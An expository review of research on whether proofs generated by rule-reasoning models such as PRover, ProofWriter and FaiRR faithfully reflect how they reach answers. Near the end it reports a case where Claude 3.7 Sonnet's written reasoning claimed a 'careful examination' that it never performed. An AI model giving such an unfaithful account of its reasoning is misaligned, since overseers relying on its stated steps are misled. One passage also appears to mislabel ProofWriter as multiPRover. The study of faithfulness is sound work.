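In *ProoFVer (2021)*, a paper on a fact-checking system, participants predicted the system's verdict correctly 81.67% of the time when they saw its proof and 69.44% when they saw only the retrieved evidence. This result supports showing one proof in a system whose verdict follows from the proof by fixed rules, but we can't tell from it whether a second or third proof would help.

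Hase and Bansal (2020) came closer to testing this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They asked students to predict what a model would do on new inputs, before and after seeing explanations of its behavior. One group saw a combination of four kinds of explanation. Participants rated the combination among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on film reviews and 0.3 on income data, both well within the margin of error. Asking people what they think of several proofs would therefore be a poor substitute for testing what they learn from them.

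More explanations also take more effort to read. In the user study from *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), 15 of the 21 people who answered a question about the drawbacks of additional explanations mentioned cognitive load.

Later work on rule-bases has mostly aimed for one short proof. Qu and colleagues designed IBR to avoid branches that make a proof longer than necessary. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write correct proofs with few wasted steps, and the best model got 93.5% of the proofs right on ProofWriter's data. They argue that redundant steps make a proof harder to interpret and undermine trust in it. A second complete proof is different from a redundant step within the first, so this isn't quite an objection to multiPRover. But a reader has to read both proofs,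 and the benefit is clearest when the proofs rely on different facts.

Saha also studied structured explanations outside rule-bases. In *ExplaGraphs* (2021), Saha, Yadav and colleagues asked models to decide whether an argument supports or counters a belief, and to draw a graph of the commonsense knowledge that connects the two. The best model, which used PRover's ILP, produced a correct graph for 20% of the test examples by an automatic measure, compared with 83.5% for graphs written by people.

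## Do the proofs show how the model reached its answer?

A proof that comes with an answer can be good in three ways. It can match the gold proof, which is what proof accuracy measures. It can be logically sound, so that the answer follows by the steps shown. It can also be faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as accurately reflecting the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing.

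A proof can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a network answers "true" whenever the rule-base is long, and a separate module produces a correct proof. The proof matches the gold proof and is sound, but it isn't faithful. Now suppose a network concludes that current runs through the circuit because it wrongly applies R6, the rule that requires a switch. A proof graph containing R6 would be faithful but unsound. Matching and soundness differ mainly when a statement doesn't follow from the rule-base. The dataset records the shallowest failing branch, so a graph that shows another failing branch may be just as correct and still score zero.

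Someone who only wants to know whether Bob is green needs only a sound proof, which they can check themselves. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to find the cause of an error or predict what the model will do with the next rule-base. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction because of reasoning the model never used.

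They also warn about systems in which an extra component learns to write explanations from examples of good ones, because this training favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Much the same concern applies to PRover's node and edge modules, since their training doesn't reward them for matching what the answer module does.

### What Saha and colleagues claimed

Saha and colleagues call PRover "interpretable" and describe its proofs as rationales for its answers. They don't claim that PRover computes the answer from the proof. They call that design, in which the answer module would take the node and edge predictions as input, "another modeling choice". They come closest to claiming that PRover itself works this way when they attribute its success on deeper questions partly to a bias towards "proof-based predictions".

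The papers do claim that the answer and the proof are consistent. Their evidence is that full accuracy (answer and proof both right) is almost the same as proof accuracy, so a right proof nearly always comes with a right answer.

How much this shows depends on how often the answer and the proof could have disagreed. If 99.3% of answers and 87.1% of proofs are right, both must be right on at least 99.3 + 87.1 − 100 = 86.4% of questions and at most 87.1%. The table gives these limits for several tests, along with the full accuracy we would expect if the answer and the proof were statistically independent. We calculated the limits and expected values from the published scores, since Saha and colleagues don't give them. The last two rows use scores from Sun and colleagues, who retrained PRover on only 1,000 questions.

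| Test | Answers right (%) | Proofs right (%) | Possible full accuracy (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DU5 | 99.3 | 87.1 | 86.4–87.1 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| DU5, depth 5 only | 99.3 | 65.1 | 64.4–65.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Birds-Electricity | 86.5 | 80.7 | 67.2–80.7 | 69.8 | 80.5 |
| DU5, 1,000 training questions | 51.3 | 28.0 | 0–28.0 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Birds-Electricity, 1,000 training questions | 50.4 | 59.5 | 9.9–59.5 | 30.0 | 29.9 |

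On DU5, the match between full accuracy and proof accuracy shows very little, because almost any model with these scores would produce it. The wrong proofs on depth-5 questions are more informative. PRover gives a right answer with a wrong proof on 34% of these questions, and when its proof is wrong, its answer is still right 98% of the time. Errors in the proof therefore rarely affect the answer, but this doesn't prove that the two come from separate processes, since many of the wrong proofs are nearly right.

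Birds-Electricity is better evidence for Saha and colleagues. The observed 80.5% is far above the 69.8% we would expect by chance. The answer is almost always right when the proof is right, but only 31% of the time when the proof is wrong. The answer and the proof are clearly related here, but this could simply be because some questions are harder than others. Both depend on the same RoBERTa vectors, so a question that produces poor vectors is likely to get a wrong answer and a wrong proof, even if neither influences the other.

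The rows with 1,000 training questions show that PRover's design doesn't keep its proofs and answers consistent. PRover produced thousands of correct proofs on these tests, but its answers to the same questions were barely more accurate than random guessing. The answer module had learned almost nothing at that point, so the fully trained model doesn't behave this way, but the result shows that PRover can produce a correct proof without being able to use it to answer the question.

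Full accuracy is also flawed as a measure of consistency for a more basic reason: it only counts cases where everything is correct. If PRover wrongly answers "true", its graph might support "true", which would be consistent, or "false", which wouldn't, but both count as failures. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using gold labels to test faithfulness because an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes.

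### Deleting sentences

Deleting a sentence from the rule-base and asking the question again can also show whether the model's answer depends on that sentence. Clark and colleagues did this with RuleTakers, and Saha and colleagues repeated it with PRover on the DU5 test questions without negation. A sentence counts as critical if it appears in every gold proof of the statement, because the statement no longer follows without it. The test compares the critical sentences with those whose deletion changes the model's answer.

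RuleTakers identified exactly the right set of critical sentences for 74.5% of questions, and PRover for 78.1%. When deleting a sentence changed the answer, the sentence was critical 98.7% of the time for both models. But deleting a critical sentence left either model's answer unchanged about 13% of the time, even though the conclusion needs that sentence. That is a high error rate for models that answer over 99% of ordinary questions correctly, and it suggests that their answers don't always depend on the full chain of rules.

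PRover does slightly better than RuleTakers on this test, which compares the model's answer with the gold proof and doesn't use the proof graph that PRover generated. Saha and colleagues present the test as a weaker alternative to proof generation because it fails when the rule-base contains negation and doesn't show how the sentences connect.

The missing experiment would use PRover's own graphs, especially the wrong ones. Suppose PRover correctly answers that current runs through the circuit, but its graph contains R6 (for circuits with a switch) instead of R7 (for circuits without one). If we delete R6, the correct answer is still "true" because R7 applies, but a network that relied on R6 should now answer "false". If we delete only R7, the correct answer becomes "false", but a network that relied on R6 should still answer "true". If PRover answers correctly both times, its graph did not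 faithfully show how it reached the original answer.

Repeating this test over many questions would show how often the answer depends on the sentences in the graph rather than those outside it. Questions with several proofs would need separate treatment, because the conclusion may still follow from another proof after a sentence is deleted. The NAF node has no sentence to delete, but one could add the fact whose absence it represents. These tests only require running a trained model, and Saha and colleagues released theirs.

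Even a good result would not settle the question, because deletion tests of this kind usually assume that each part of the input contributes independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, and a fact and the rule that uses it don't. The test would also show only which sentences matter, not whether the network combines them in the order of the proof's arrows. It would still give a degree of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because they doubt that any explanation of a neural network can be perfectly faithful.

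### Systems that build the answer from steps

Tafjord and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that PRover "believed" its proofs, by which they mean that its answer module would confirm each step if queried. This is hard to check because PRover's graphs leave out the intermediate conclusions.

Their own system, ProofWriter, comes in two versions. The one-pass version writes the answer and then the whole proof as a single string, and they concede that this proof is also post hoc. The iterative version produces one conclusion at a time. Given that Bob is big and that big people are rough, it writes "Bob is rough" and names the two sentences it used. It then adds this conclusion to the rule-base and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. Finally, a simple program looks for the statement or its negation among the conclusions and answers accordingly.

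The one-pass version of ProofWriter got 96.2% of the proofs right on DU5, against 87.1% for PRover. But it has 11 billion parameters, far more than PRover, so the gap may partly reflect its size. ProofWriter may also have had an easier task, since it writes "None" when a statement has no proof, whereas PRover has to draw the failing branch.

The iterative version of multiPRover got 97.0% of the Birds-Electricity proofs right, compared with 80.5% for PRover. Model size can't fully explain the gain, because the one-pass version is just as large and scored 84.5%. Some of the gain may come from the training data, because the iterative version trained only on rule-bases from the shallower datasets, and RuleTakers also did much better on the circuits in this dataset after shallower training.

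The benefit of working in steps is clearest on proofs deeper than those in training. Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on proofs of depth 3 or less, using a corrected version of the data, and tested them at depth 5. The one-pass version got 27.4% of the proofs right and the iterative version 87.8%. They also asked the one-pass model about each step of its own proofs. At depth 5, it gave a correct proof and confirmed every step on only 13.8% of questions. This shows that a model can write a correct proof and still reject at least one of its steps when asked about it, as this one did for about half of its correct proofs.

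Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, argue that even iterative ProofWriter isn't faithful enough. At each step it has access to the whole rule-base, and it writes the conclusion before naming the sentences that support it. It could therefore derive a conclusion from one set of sentences and cite another. Their system splits each step among three networks. The first chooses a rule, the second chooses facts to go with it, and the third receives only that rule and those facts and writes a conclusion.

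Sanyal and colleagues found cases where ProofWriter's conclusion can't have come from the sentences it cited. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", it correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it wrote "Dave is quiet" and cited the rule and the fact about Chris. The rule-base doesn't mention Dave, but the name is common in the training data.

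They then tested both systems systematically by replacing names or attributes with words that don't occur in training:

| What changed | ProofWriter answers (%) | FaiRR answers (%) | ProofWriter proofs (%) | FaiRR proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 89.6 | 96.8 | 88.4 | 95.9 |
| Attributes | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | 94.8 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 94.3 |

FaiRR does much better than ProofWriter with new subjects and slightly worse with new attributes. ProofWriter does better when both change than when only the subjects do, so unfamiliar words alone don't explain its weakness. FaiRR also does worse on proofs deeper than those it trained on, mainly because it tends to stop too early. At depth 5, it gets 68.1% right, compared with 82.3% for iterative ProofWriter.

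Sanyal and colleagues left PRover out of these tests because it had been trained on closed-world data, and the tests used a version of the data in which a statement can also be "unknown". So we don't know how PRover would handle new names. FaiRR's design guarantees that when its last network writes a conclusion, that conclusion can't depend on an uncited sentence. But the design doesn't show why FaiRR chose the rule and facts it cites, and FaiRR gives no proof when the answer is "unknown".

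PRobr computes its answer partly from the predicted proof, but it still gave a right answer without a matching proof on at least 17% of the Birds-Electricity questions. Making the answer depend on the proof evidently isn't enough to make the answer follow from it. IBR instead fixes its answer before it starts on the proof, so its steps can't show how it found the answer, though they may show how it found the proof. Its proofs were just as good (93.7% right, compared with 93.5%) when Qu and colleagues didn't train it to answer questions at all.

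### Whether the networks apply the rules at all

If a network gets its answers from statistical patterns in the questions, no proof can faithfully show how it reached them. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, relies on such patterns when solving simple logic puzzles they created.

Zhang and colleagues generated the puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements are true. The answers-first method decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every possible puzzle, though with different frequencies, so a model that had learned to apply rules should do equally well on both. BERT trained on rules-first puzzles got 97.5% of new ones right at depth 5, but only 75.0% of answers-first puzzles.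 At depth 6 the scores were 95.5% and 57.3%. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem, since accuracy at depth 5 fell from 98.1% to 55.6% when they changed the answers-first method to produce more alternative proofs.

The network was large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once. This version solved every puzzle up to depth 10, but training led to a different solution.

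One pattern BERT used was the number of rules. More rules make statements easier to prove, and 93% of the statements in rules-first puzzles with 80 rules were true. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data to remove this pattern, accuracy on answers-first puzzles of depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They argue that removing all such patterns is infeasible because there are too many and combinations of them predict the answer even better.

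This shortcut would help little on the RuleTakers data, where each rule-base comes with roughly as many true statements as false ones. But models trained on that data have shown other shortcuts. Those trained on DU0 learned to call every unstated fact false, and ProofWriter's "Dave" suggests it had learned which names to expect. Training on proofs may help, since a network can't work out which arrows to draw by counting rules. But PRover's answer module can still use a shortcut while the other two modules draw a correct proof.

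Later researchers have tried to design problems without these shortcuts. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes training problems with random strings in place of meaningful words. To make a statement unprovable, the generator corrupts one randomly chosen premise in its proof, so solvable and unsolvable problems look alike. Such precautions are still needed with newer training methods. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models learned shortcuts from flawed data under both supervised training and reinforcement learning, although their task was to work out what people believe, not to apply rules.

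### Newer models and written reasoning

*Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) presents a network that answers RuleTakers questions without giving proofs. The network passes its internal vectors through the same block repeatedly and controls when to stop. After training on 5,000 questions, it got 97.6% of 3,000 test questions right, using an average of 5.2 passes. The number of passes may indicate how hard a question was for the network, but it doesn't show which rules the network used.

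Most large language models can instead write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more like iterative ProofWriter than like PRover, since the model can use each step in writing the next, though it can also ignore earlier steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, working on a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition without its extended thinking mode. The model tried n = 2, found that it failed, and then stated that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The text contains no such examination, yet the final answer was correct. The paper attributes this to training that rewards only correct final answers, which does not reward a model for making each step valid or for writing down what it really did. It therefore predicts that newer models will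 take such shortcuts too, unless their training changes.

Much of the current work checks whether written steps are sound. *VeriCoT* (2025) applies logical consistency checks to a model's reasoning, and its three tests use ProofWriter's data, tax law questions and biomedical questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks models to judge whether a proof is correct and to find the first error. It grades them mostly against verdicts from a proof system called Athena. Checks like these would catch the gap in the Putnam answer, but they can't establish faithfulness, because a model may guess the answer first and then build a proof that passes every check. Even so, a machine-checked proof makes the answer safe to rely on, however the model found it.
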